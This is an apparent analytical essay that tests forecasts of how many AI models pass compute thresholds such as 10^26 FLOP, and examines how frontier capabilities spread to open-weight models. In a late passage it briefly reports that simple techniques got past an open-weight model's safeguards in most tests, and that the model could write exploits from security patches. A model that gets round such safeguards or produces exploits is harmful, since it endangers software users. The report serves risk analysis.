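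The forecast requires even more than that comparison suggests, because it counts only the final runs of published models. One gigawatt in 2026 is about 3% of the 29.6 gigawatts of AI data centre capacity that Stanford HAI reports. In the median scenario, the share going to these runs has to rise from about 3% to 50% in four years. OpenAI spent only about 7% of its 2024 compute budget on them. Ten gigawatts for final runs in 2030 would be more plausible than 50.

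This weakens the forecast for the largest models much more than the forecast for the total number of models above 10^26 FLOP. If every model in 2030 had a fifth of the projected compute, the largest run would still use about 500 times the 10^26 threshold, and most notable models that year could still pass it, but the number above 10^28 FLOP would drop sharply.

### Why the two forecasts drift apart

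The forecast based on past sizes and Kumar and Manning's forecast based on a compute budget nearly agree until the end of 2026, then diverge quickly. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the shortcut from the previous section, with 15 models in every tenfold band, to Epoch AI's starting point of 10 models in 2025 and its 4.6-fold growth.

| Models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of | From past sizes | From a compute budget | Shortcut with 10 models in 2025 and 4.6× growth |
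|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| 2026 | 30 | 24 | 30 |
| 2027 | 80 | 47 | 60 |

The different starting points explain the early gap. Epoch AI already knew about Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, whereas Kumar and Manning's count for 2025 implies a largest run of 2.9 × 10^26. At 15 models a band, that difference is worth three models:

15 × log10(4.6 ÷ 2.9) = 3

The higher start and faster growth account for about 13 of the 33 extra models by the end of 2027. The other 20 come from the shape of the distribution. Kumar and Manning put equal numbers of models in each tenfold band, but in the historical data the bands below the top one contain many more models.

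The median scenario adds 50 models above 10^26 FLOP in 2027. It has 11 models close in size to the largest run in 2030, and that count grows 11% a year, so there would be about eight in 2027. Roughly 40 of the 50 must therefore be in the next size band down, where Kumar and Manning's method would put about 15.

Neither compute nor money rules out the higher number. An average model in that lower band takes about 4% of the compute of the largest run, so 40 of them together take 1.6 times as much as that run. If we start from GPT-4's cost per operation and assume that a dollar buys 1.49 times as much compute each year, 40 models averaging 4 × 10^26 FLOP would cost around $5 billion in 2027. Anthropic spent nearly twice that on compute in the third quarter of 2026.

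The count depends on whether enough developers will want to train such models. The long history may be a poor guide to this, because for much of the period since 2010 university groups could publish notable models that were small by the standards of the day. Stanford HAI counts 87 notable models from industry in 2025 and one from academia. A company will spend a hundred million dollars on a model far smaller than the largest only if it expects customers or some other benefit. Some companies will, but a pattern that universities helped create is weak evidence of how many. Kumar and Manning's equal bands rest on only four years of data, so the truth could easily be somewhere between them and the long-run pattern.

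### What both forecasts leave out

Neither forecast includes models that companies never reveal. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI bought enough research and development compute in 2024, beyond what it used for the final training runs of released models, for at most 11 more runs the size of GPT-4.5's. The number of hidden runs must be far lower, because OpenAI also used that compute for scaling experiments, synthetic data and basic research. But even one or two hidden runs at each leading lab would noticeably raise the count of models close to the largest in size.

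The count deliberately excludes post-trained versions. Epoch AI found 70 notable base models for 2023, while Stanford HAI, which didn't limit its count to base models, found 119. Some of the difference comes from later additions to the database, so the ratio of 1.7 is only a rough guide to how much the total would rise if prominent versions counted separately. Including the many modified versions that outsiders make from downloadable models would raise it further.

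Missing compute figures also lower the count. Epoch AI thought this would matter little by 2030, because the number of notable base models with known compute had been growing faster than the total. If both trends continued, the share with known compute would rise from 63% in 2023 to 90% in 2030. But leading developers now disclose less than they used to. Epoch AI can estimate a model's compute from its benchmark scores, but those estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is enough to put many models on the wrong side of a threshold.

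The largest omission may be smaller models that nobody considers notable. Of the 324 models above 10^23 FLOP that Epoch AI knew of in May 2025, only 84 were both notable and had specific compute estimates, so the forecast would have captured about a quarter. The largest training run then used several thousand times more compute than 10^23 FLOP. In the median scenario, the largest run in 2030 will be about as far above 10^26 FLOP, so the forecast could miss a similar share of new models that year.

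How large it is depends partly on the definition of "notable". At GPT-4's cost per operation, a model of 10^23 FLOP costs about $190,000, too little to qualify under a million-dollar rule. A model of 10^26 FLOP should still cost about $13 million in 2030, so nearly every publicly known one would qualify. But Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a guide to what its database covers, now sets the cost threshold at a million dollars or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater. It also requires more than 5,000 citations for a model to qualify by citations, while the database's overview gives 1,000.

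The forecast counts models above a fixed compute threshold, but it relies on the 1% rule, whose threshold rises as the largest training runs grow. Among models trained at about the same time, cost rises roughly in line with compute. Once the largest run passes 10^28 FLOP, which happens in 2028 in the median scenario, a new model trained with 10^26 FLOP will no longer qualify as notable for its cost. It would have to qualify through its users, citations, performance or historical importance, or at the discretion of Epoch AI's staff. The database could therefore contain fewer than 235 such models in 2030 even if developers had trained many more.

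## What has been counted since the forecasts were made

Enough time has passed to check the early years of both forecasts. For the end of 2025, Kumar and Manning expected 7 models above 10^26 FLOP and Epoch AI expected 10. For the end of 2026, Kumar and Manning's median is 24 and Epoch AI's is 30, with about 10 in Epoch AI's conservative scenario and about 80 in its aggressive one.

Nobody has published a reliable count for either date at 10^25, 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP. The evidence is a careful list from mid-2025, a few estimates for later models, and a disclosure by Anthropic in early December 2026. It suggests that the largest run is about as big as Kumar and Manning expected, but that fewer models than they expected have come close to it.

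### The list stops in mid-2025

Epoch AI's list has 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP, plus 22 that its researchers thought were probably smaller but couldn't rule out. If all 33 belong on the list, the true number in mid-2025 was between 33 and 55. The shortcut based on Kumar and Manning's method gives about 44 by the end of that year, so the forecast looks reasonable at this threshold. This is a weak test, because most of the 33 models were already public when Kumar and Manning made the forecast.

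To find models that might have been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI went through the releases of companies with enough hardware, such as Google, Meta and ByteDance. It then searched benchmark leaderboards for models that scored at least as well as the weakest model known to have passed that threshold. Video models have no standard benchmarks, so it compared them with Meta's Movie Gen, which took slightly less than 10^25 FLOP to train. It listed OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 because users preferred their videos to Movie Gen's and both companies had plenty of chips.

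Only nine of the 33 entries have estimates that Epoch AI calls high-precision. Fourteen are low-precision and ten are speculative, and eight of those ten have no number. In its main database, Epoch AI labels an estimate "speculative" if it could be wrong by a factor of 30 in either direction.

The list has neither GPT-5 nor Grok 4, both released in the summer of 2025. Epoch AI still updates the main database, most recently in November 2026, but a search for models above a compute threshold returns only those with a compute estimate. Stanford HAI notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive models. Stanford HAI's yearly report draws on the same database, so it can't supply the missing estimates.

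### Guessing compute from test scores

When a developer discloses too little to estimate a model's training compute directly, Epoch AI can estimate it from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve to models with known training compute, then finds the amount of compute that matches the score of the model being estimated. The final estimate is the median across benchmarks. To account for better training methods, Epoch AI fits the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

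Epoch AI held out models with known compute and estimated their compute from their scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5. Qwen2.5-72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP but was estimated at 1.5 × 10^25. A Llama 3 model that took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP was estimated at 2 × 10^25. A count based on these estimates would wrongly put both models above the EU's threshold.

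The curves also go out of date as training methods improve. If methods improve threefold a year, the rate that 80,000 Hours uses, curves fitted to models from mid-2024 would overstate the compute of a mid-2026 model ninefold. A model that took 5 × 10^25 FLOP would appear to have taken 4.5 × 10^26. Epoch AI declined to give a figure for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro for this reason.

Training compute is even harder to estimate for reasoning models. Reinforcement learning raises their scores for relatively little training compute, and using more compute when they answer raises the scores further. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that the new techniques could match a model's performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. A curve fitted to older models could therefore overstate a reasoning model's compute by a factor of ten, in addition to the error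 from other improvements. Epoch AI doesn't use the method on OpenAI's o1 and o3 or on Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the list includes them without compute estimates.

Even for a model that doesn't reason at length, the method can give a very different answer from a hardware estimate. The benchmark figure for GPT-4.5 is 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. But when Epoch AI estimated what the run cost, it started from the hardware, because it had better evidence about that. It thought OpenAI had used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. With the middle of both ranges, one-third utilisation and 16-bit arithmetic:

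63,000 × 10^15 × 1/3 × (1.04 × 10^7) = 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP

The hardware estimate is above the 10^26 threshold and more than three times the benchmark figure, which is below it. Even the low ends of both ranges give about 10^26. The hardware estimate is probably closer to the true value, though lower utilisation would reduce it.

### More chips, smaller flagship

The forecasts assume that more computing power leads to more large models. In 2025, the world's stock of AI chips tripled and OpenAI's research and development compute spending nearly doubled, to a projected $9 billion, but GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5.

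Epoch AI attributes this mostly to better post-training methods. Until 2024, developers typically used about a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Around September 2024, they found ways to make reinforcement learning work at scale, and tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, a model like GPT-4.5 might cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new techniques, spending the same $2 million on post-training could bring a model with only $20 million of pretraining to the same overall level, reducing the total cost from $202 million to $22 million.

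OpenAI could in principle have applied those techniques to GPT-4.5, or to something bigger. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time and the compute for experiments. Running a large model through its training environments is slow, good post-training data takes time to design and collect, and Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve, though Epoch AI isn't sure how much that mattered.

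Like OpenAI, other developers held back on compute. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its compute, even though the largest runs were growing much faster. Transformer notes that Grok 4, the largest known model of 2025, was not markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

Chips were also scarcer than the global totals suggest. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000, probably more. That would have tied up about half of OpenAI's chips for three months, when serving users took 44% of its compute by one estimate. He said this would have been "pretty irresponsible". He added that a hundredfold jump in model size every two years, roughly what people had come to expect of the GPT series, would require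 capacity to grow tenfold every year. A jump every three years would still require almost fivefold growth a year.

Much of the rest went on experiments. Denain and Wu found that final training runs take only a minority of research and development compute spending, even at MiniMax, which spent just $141 million on such compute over a year. A lab can therefore use an entire new data centre for experiments and serving customers without adding a large model to the count.

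### Twelve releases, four base models

The number of product launches is also a poor measure of the number of frontier-scale models. For the year to the end of March 2025, Epoch AI's cost estimates for OpenAI cover at least twelve releases: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, the video model Sora Turbo, GPT-4.5, five reasoning models, and updates of GPT-4o for image generation, search and operating a computer. Epoch AI presumes that OpenAI made the reasoning models by further training GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, using between 1% and 30% of the base model's compute. That leaves about four base models, and only GPT-4.5 is likely to have passed 10^26 FLOP.

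OpenAI kept up its pace in 2025. Stanford HAI credits it with 19 notable models that year, more than any other developer. A count of large training runs would be much lower.

Sometimes two products even share the same underlying model. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Alberto explains in *Nine Things About Claude Mythos 5 That Matter* that they are the same model, but Fable has added safety classifiers that block or downgrade some answers. The forecasts would count them as one model, although customers see two with different abilities.

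### Room for hundreds of GPT-4s

The gap between what developers could train and what they released is now enormous. The site in Lee's December 2025 calculation, Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta, could do 23 GPT-4-scale runs a month, or about 70 in the time that OpenAI took to train the original. In FLOP, that is:

23 × (2.1 × 10^25) = 4.8 × 10^26 a month

Training the 25 models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list that have numerical compute estimates took about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP in total, and Grok-3 accounted for more than a third of that. This site could have repeated all 25 training runs in under three months.

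Lee expected SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 to have more than twice Fairwater Atlanta's capacity by the end of 2026, enough for roughly one run of GPT-6 Astra's size each month. By the end of 2027, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin site should be able to complete over 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month, or one run of GPT-6 Astra's size in about six days.

These are theoretical maximums, since no company would give a whole site to final training runs all year. But even a tenth of Fairwater Atlanta's capacity would produce more than 25 GPT-4-scale models a year, and the site has produced far fewer. A company would rather have a few good models and enough chips to run them than 25 similar ones. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a page that collects its recent research, includes a May 2026 finding that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.

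This is a problem for any forecast that starts from a compute budget. Chip supply sets an upper limit on the number of large models, but in 2025 developers were so far below the limit that it had little to do with the actual number. The forecast based on past model sizes is less affected, because it extrapolates how many models developers publish, but it still assumes that model sizes will rise with the budget for the largest cluster.

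### Larger base models in 2026

Epoch AI expected the pause in scaling to be temporary. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that starts at 1% of pretraining compute would match it within eight months, and tripling it again would then take about as much compute as tripling pretraining. In September 2025, Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more compute to train than GPT-4.5, though it said that shortages of data or training environments might prevent this.

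The prediction was right. GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10^27 FLOP to train, 4 to 16 times as much as GPT-4.5, depending on the estimate for GPT-4.5.

In April 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #3* described the first Mythos model as larger than Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models. Mowshowitz thought its capabilities were about what one would expect from its size and date, and that the main change was that Anthropic could once again make a larger model useful. According to Alberto, Anthropic planned to remove Fable 5 from its ordinary subscriptions after two weeks and charge by use until it had enough serving capacity.

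For months, none of this changed the public record for the largest training run. In mid-2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known run. Fivefold growth for a year would have raised the record to 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI could estimate the size of xAI's models from training time, hardware and public statements by the company and Elon Musk, but it had much less information about models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The unchanged record is therefore weak evidence that nobody had trained anything bigger.

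Many leading models are also smaller than outsiders might have guessed, so secrecy is only part of the explanation. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer gave the company's figures for pretraining loss, a measure of how well a base model predicts text. Kaplan was responding to a similar disclosure by OpenAI and remarked that labs rarely share such data. *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

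The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) quotes Anthropic's remark that many of them used "considerably less", and adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" leaves room for exceptions. He thinks Mythos and Fable were probably above 10^26 FLOP, and perhaps Opus 5.5 too, while Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were probably below it. Those are guesses, but the disclosure is the best evidence available for 2026, since it comes from the developer and covers a whole year of releases. Because of it, gaps in the data can't be filled by assuming that every new model from a leading lab is above 10^26.

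### Around ten models above 10^26 FLOP

The table has the main candidates for a count at 10^26 FLOP.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6 × 10^25 from benchmarks, 2 × 10^26 from hardware | Probably |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26, speculative | Doubtful |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | Yes |
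| Claude Mythos | April 2026 | Undisclosed | Probably |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Nearly 10^27 | Yes |

Opus 4 is a doubtful entry because Epoch AI's range for it runs from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP. If Nesov is right about Opus 4.5 to 4.8, Opus 4 was probably below the threshold too, unless Anthropic made its later Opus models smaller. The two Grok models may also belong in a single entry, since their estimates are close enough that Grok 4 could be mostly Grok 3 with more reinforcement learning.

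That makes between one and four identifiable models by the end of 2025, while Kumar and Manning forecast 7 and Epoch AI forecast 10. Google is missing from the table because its recent models have no usable estimates. It has more than enough chips to have trained several, but it would have needed to train at least three to bring the total to 7, and at least six to bring it to 10.

The largest run, GPT-6 Astra, used close to the 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP that the shortcut gives for 2026. That is about a quarter of what Epoch AI's median scenario implies for September 2026, which is one reason to expect fewer models above 10^26 FLOP than in that scenario. If the largest run is 10^27 FLOP, a new model above 10^26 FLOP is within a factor of ten of it. Kumar and Manning's method gives about 15 models a year in that range, while Epoch AI's median scenario gives about seven.

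Seven seems plausible. GPT-6 Astra and Mythos are two, Opus 5.5 may be a third, and Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and OpenAI could account for the rest. Fifteen is hard to reconcile with the Anthropic disclosure. Anthropic is one of the industry's biggest buyers of compute, and if only two or three of its base models passed 10^26 FLOP in a year, few smaller developers are likely to have trained more.

Adding seven models to about three from 2025 gives roughly ten by the end of 2026. This is a guess and could easily be off by a factor of two, but it is much closer to Epoch AI's conservative scenario than to either median. The scenario's number would then be right, but not for the reasons behind it. It was based on the assumptions that AI would disappoint and spending would level off, whereas spending has kept climbing and the labs have found other uses for the chips.

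No identifiable model has exceeded 10^27 FLOP, though GPT-6 Astra has if its estimate is slightly too low. The shortcut gives one such model for 2026, and Nesov's projection for the largest run that year is also just above the threshold, at 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. In 2025, You told Transformer that he didn't expect a pretraining run of that size until 2027.

RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) is a forecasting question about whether anyone will train a model with at least 10^27 FLOP before June 2027. The organisers will use the developer's statement to settle the question if there is one. Otherwise they will use Epoch AI's estimate, whatever its confidence grade, so a figure that might be wrong by a factor of 30 could decide the answer.

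## How frontier capabilities spread without frontier-scale training

Only about ten known models have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, but developers can match some of them with far less compute. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. It scores 148 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, while Grok 4, which took about 86 times as much compute, scores 147. At least four other models below 10^25 FLOP are within three points of Grok 4. This comparison is extreme because Grok 4 scores unusually low for its compute, and the scores have margins of error of several points. Still, a given capability takes less compute to reach every year, so the number of models that have it grows faster than the number above a fixed compute threshold.

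### Falling costs help followers and leaders

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe training as two conversions. Money buys operations, and operations buy performance:

performance = f_a(f_h(dollars))

Here f_h is the price-performance of the hardware and f_a is algorithmic efficiency. Both improve over time, which has two effects. The "access effect" is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The "performance effect" is that a given budget buys more performance, so the biggest spenders, who were already ahead, can develop new capabilities.

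Suppose a capability costs $1 billion to train today (an invented price), better methods cut the compute needed to a third each year, and a dollar buys 1.49 times as much compute each year. The price then falls about 4.5-fold a year, or about tenfold every 18 months. A developer with $100 million can afford the capability after 18 months, and one with $10 million can afford it after three years. But in 18 months, a leading developer spending $1 billion will be able to train a model that would have cost $10 billion today.

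Leaders therefore tend to find new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, and others follow. Pilz and colleagues add that leaders have historically raised their spending faster than everyone else and may keep their best methods to themselves, which widens the gap. The gap closes where extra performance has no use. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so nobody gains much from being ahead. But in trading or a lawsuit, even a slight lead over the opponent's model may be worth a lot.

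### A 2025 capability in 2028

If a capability took 10^26 FLOP in 2025 and efficiency triples every year, then in 2028 it takes:

10^26 ÷ 3^3 = 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP

Chips also get cheaper. If the cost per operation starts at GPT-4's level, the training run would cost roughly $80 million in 2025 and a little under $1 million in 2028.

We can estimate how this affects the number of models by using the earlier shortcut of 15 models in every tenfold band of size. The only change is that the threshold now falls by a factor of three each year.

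| Year | Compute the capability needs (FLOP) | New models with enough compute for it | New models above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 10^26 | 7 | 7 |
| 2026 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 23 | 16 |
| 2027 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 40 | 25 |
| 2028 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 56 | 35 |
| Total | | 126 | 83 |

The shortcut seems to overestimate the number of models above 10^26 FLOP in 2026 by about a factor of two, so the difference between the columns is more useful than the totals. The difference would be even clearer if the largest training run stopped growing. Developers would release the same number of models above 10^26 FLOP each year, but the number released with enough compute for the capability would still rise by about seven a year.

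Enough compute doesn't guarantee the capability. The developer also needs the data and the methods, and the table assumes that everyone gets better methods at the same time.

### How fast do methods improve?

Tripling is a reasonable middle figure, but the estimates vary a lot. In 2024 Ho and colleagues analysed hundreds of language models and found that efficiency had grown 2.8-fold a year, or about 22,000-fold in a decade. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gets higher figures by combining many tests into one capability scale. It uses Meta's Llama models to measure how much capability extra compute buys, then converts the yearly improvement that compute can't explain into an equivalent amount of compute. With the first Llama family as the yardstick, the calculation is:

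e^(0.30 ÷ 0.18) ≈ 5-fold a year

The 95% interval runs from a factor of 2 to a factor of 10. Other versions of the calculation give estimates between 4 and 8, and the widest interval starts at 1, which would mean no progress.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues reached a lower estimate in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), where they tried to find out which inventions the gains came from. They trained small models with individual improvements removed and measured how much more compute each model needed. Together, the improvements they tested made training only about eight times as efficient. Adding published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested still left the total below 100-fold, or at most 1.5-fold a year since 2012.

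Most of the missing progress seems to appear only at larger scale. The researchers compared transformers, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM networks. The transformer's advantage was about eightfold at a modest level of performance and 29-fold at a higher one. Extrapolated to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, it reached 352-fold. This advantage and a better way of balancing model size against training data together account for 88%, on a logarithmic scale, of a total gain of 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The extrapolation is large, since the biggest model they trained for the comparison had 29 million parameters.

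The capability in the example would need 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 2028 if the required compute fell 2.1-fold a year, and 2 × 10^23 FLOP if it fell eightfold a year.

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that better algorithms have helped developers with a lot of compute more than small developers. This is probably right for a university group, but it is less relevant to a company like Moonshot, because a run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP is far larger than anything in the paper's experiments and so gets the full benefit of the transformer.

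Their other warning, which matters more for forecasts, is that part of what looks like yearly progress comes from using the same algorithm at ever larger scale, where its advantage over an old one is bigger. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers seems to gain 63% in efficiency a year when compared with LSTMs, but its advantage over ordinary transformers stays at twofold. A capability that developers first reached in 2025 with modern methods will take less compute to reproduce only if somebody improves on those methods, so forecasts based on past rates could be too optimistic.

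So far people have kept improving them. The study stops in 2023, so it leaves out the gains from reasoning models. Moonshot says its 2026 model, Kimi K3, scales about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world's largest open-weight AI model*. That is the company's own figure, but it is in line with the long-run estimates.

### Two years to copy GPT-3

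GPT-3 is a useful historical case because its compute was public and several groups set out to match it. OpenAI published it in May 2020. DeepMind produced a better model, Gopher, about seven months later, and Google took around 18 months to produce another better model, PaLM. Meta published OPT-175B, probably the first successful deliberate copy, in May 2022. By that September there were about 13 comparable models.

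Companies built these models, sometimes with help from universities or governments. Apparently no university, very small company or independent group had built one alone. EleutherAI, a collective of independent researchers, tried and got as far as a 20-billion-parameter model trained with less than a third of GPT-3's compute.

Meta's final run probably cost around $1.7 million, compared with about $12 million for GPT-3, mostly because Meta used better chips. The cost fell about 2.7-fold a year, more slowly than in the invented example. Better methods could have cut it further. In March 2022 DeepMind published the Chinchilla scaling laws, which implied that a much smaller model trained on more text could match GPT-3 with about 10^23 FLOP, a third of the original compute. By 2025 hundreds of models had used that much compute.

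Limited compute and a lack of attention were both barriers in those two years. DeepMind was already interested in scaling up language models when GPT-3 came out, and Google was much less interested, which probably explains most of the 11-month gap between them. No big AI company would overlook a result like GPT-3 now.

### The lag in late 2026

The best current evidence on how fast capabilities spread comes from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Their lag is the time since a closed model first performed as well. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated this lag for December 3 from an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

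Other estimates of how far open models lag use different tests. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses Epoch AI's capabilities index. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, based its estimate on METR's data on task length, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US offerings*. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking skills for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, as did Epoch AI for Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test of whether models can follow furniture assembly in photographs.

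| What the test measures | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, Artificial Analysis index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| The same, American models only | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| General ability, Epoch Capabilities Index | Average for January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Length of software tasks | Mozilla's fitted trend | 4.4 months |
| Cybersecurity, AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
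| Cybersecurity, Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Furniture assembly | Leading open-weight models | 7 months |

Some of the variation comes from when each lag was measured, because a lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released on November 4, nearly three weeks after Epoch AI published its cybersecurity figure.

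The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to public tests, and the questions can leak into the training data by accident. Open models may also need more tokens to get the same score. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Moonshot reported all of Kimi K3's results at maximum effort, which typically takes far more tokens than its rivals use in similar tests. His median guess was that the model was six months behind, whereas Raschka gives 95 days.

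For practical work, the lag is probably closer to six months than three. The private tests, the furniture test and both cybersecurity estimates are all consistent with a lag of at least six months, and they are harder to prepare for than the familiar public benchmarks.

### Copying answers and copying weights

Falling training costs alone can't explain a lag as short as six months. If costs fall 4.5-fold a year, a developer six months behind needs almost half the leader's budget. Chinese developers have much less than that. MiniMax, for example, spends roughly a sixtieth as much as OpenAI each year on research and development compute. Falling costs alone would take nearly three years to close a gap that size, yet yaroslavvb, in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, lists MiniMax among the companies that release models close behind the frontier.

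Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scores two points lower on Epoch AI's index, but it is estimated to have used about an eleventh of the training compute. Efficiency that triples every year would have reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 1.7 in that time. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, but it would have to be several times too high for that rate of improvement to explain the difference.

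One explanation is distillation, or training a model, usually a smaller one, on a larger model's outputs. The larger model's developer has already paid for the experiments and the long training run, and the follower gets worked answers to imitate. Estimates of algorithmic progress can fail to account for distillation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes distilled models because their own training compute doesn't explain their capabilities.

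It is hard to know how much distillation contributes. Mowshowitz thinks Moonshot clearly distilled Claude to make Kimi K3, but that this far from fully explains the model's capabilities. K3 is also big, with 2.8 trillion parameters. According to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3*, Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, also said the results seemed impossible to explain through distillation alone. Dylan Patel of the analysis firm SemiAnalysis credits a small, very talented team with good research on training methods and data, and points out that Chinese companies can rent chips abroad.

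Releasing weights spreads a capability more directly. Once Moonshot posts a model, anyone with suitable hardware can run it without another training run. Pilz and colleagues stress that the release is irreversible, because the developer can't recall the copies.

Most people don't have the hardware to run a model like Kimi K3, which takes up about 1.56 terabytes. Mozilla's recommended setup for serving it has at least 64 AI chips. According to Tom's Hardware, the best open model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the top of Artificial Analysis's main index, and the best that fits on a single chip scores 23 points below. Most users will rent access from a company that hosts the model. People who want to run a comparable model at home have to wait longer, though Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within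 a year.

### Do compute and secrecy keep the newest capabilities with a few developers?

The newest capabilities start with a few developers. The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. A pessimist about diffusion would expect the followers to fall further behind, because each generation takes more compute and leading labs publish less about their methods and can keep their best models private.

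Followers' lag behind the leading labs has not grown while those labs' computing power quadrupled every year, which suggests that rising compute needs are not shutting followers out. yaroslavvb estimates that the lag peaked at nearly 10 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and has since shrunk to 2 to 3.5 months. In cybersecurity, AISI found a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months more recently. Epoch AI's general estimate did rise, but only from 3 months in October 2025 to 4 in May 2026.

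If progress speeds up, the gap in ability can grow even when the lag in months stays the same. Mowshowitz remarks that "the months are denser now". These comparisons also come from a period when few leading models seem to have been as large as GPT-6 Astra, so followers haven't yet had to match many models of that size. The first evidence from larger models suggests that followers can still catch up quickly. Kimi K3.1 Pro took about two months to match the score of Fable 5.1, which probably belongs to a family above 10^26 FLOP.

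A fairly direct test of secrecy began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated software exploits by itself, and gave it only to trusted defenders. They used the head start to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, also had strong abilities of this kind. Simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of the paper's tests. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but Epoch AI separately found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

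A five-month delay gives people useful time to patch software, but it is a short time to keep a capability exclusive. The true delay may be longer, because these delays are measured from when a company announces or releases a model. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a lab kept a model entirely private, followers would also have no outputs to distil.

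The lag measures only the best follower, so it can't be used to estimate how many developers could train such a model themselves. That number matters less for now, because one company that publishes its weights can supply everyone else. But this also means the short lag depends on a few companies continuing to publish. If Moonshot and its few close competitors stopped, perhaps because the Chinese government objected or because they wanted to charge more, the lag for everybody who relies on open weights would grow by a month every month. Other developers would then have to train their own models, and the cost of training would matter much more.

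## What short timelines imply for the number of large models

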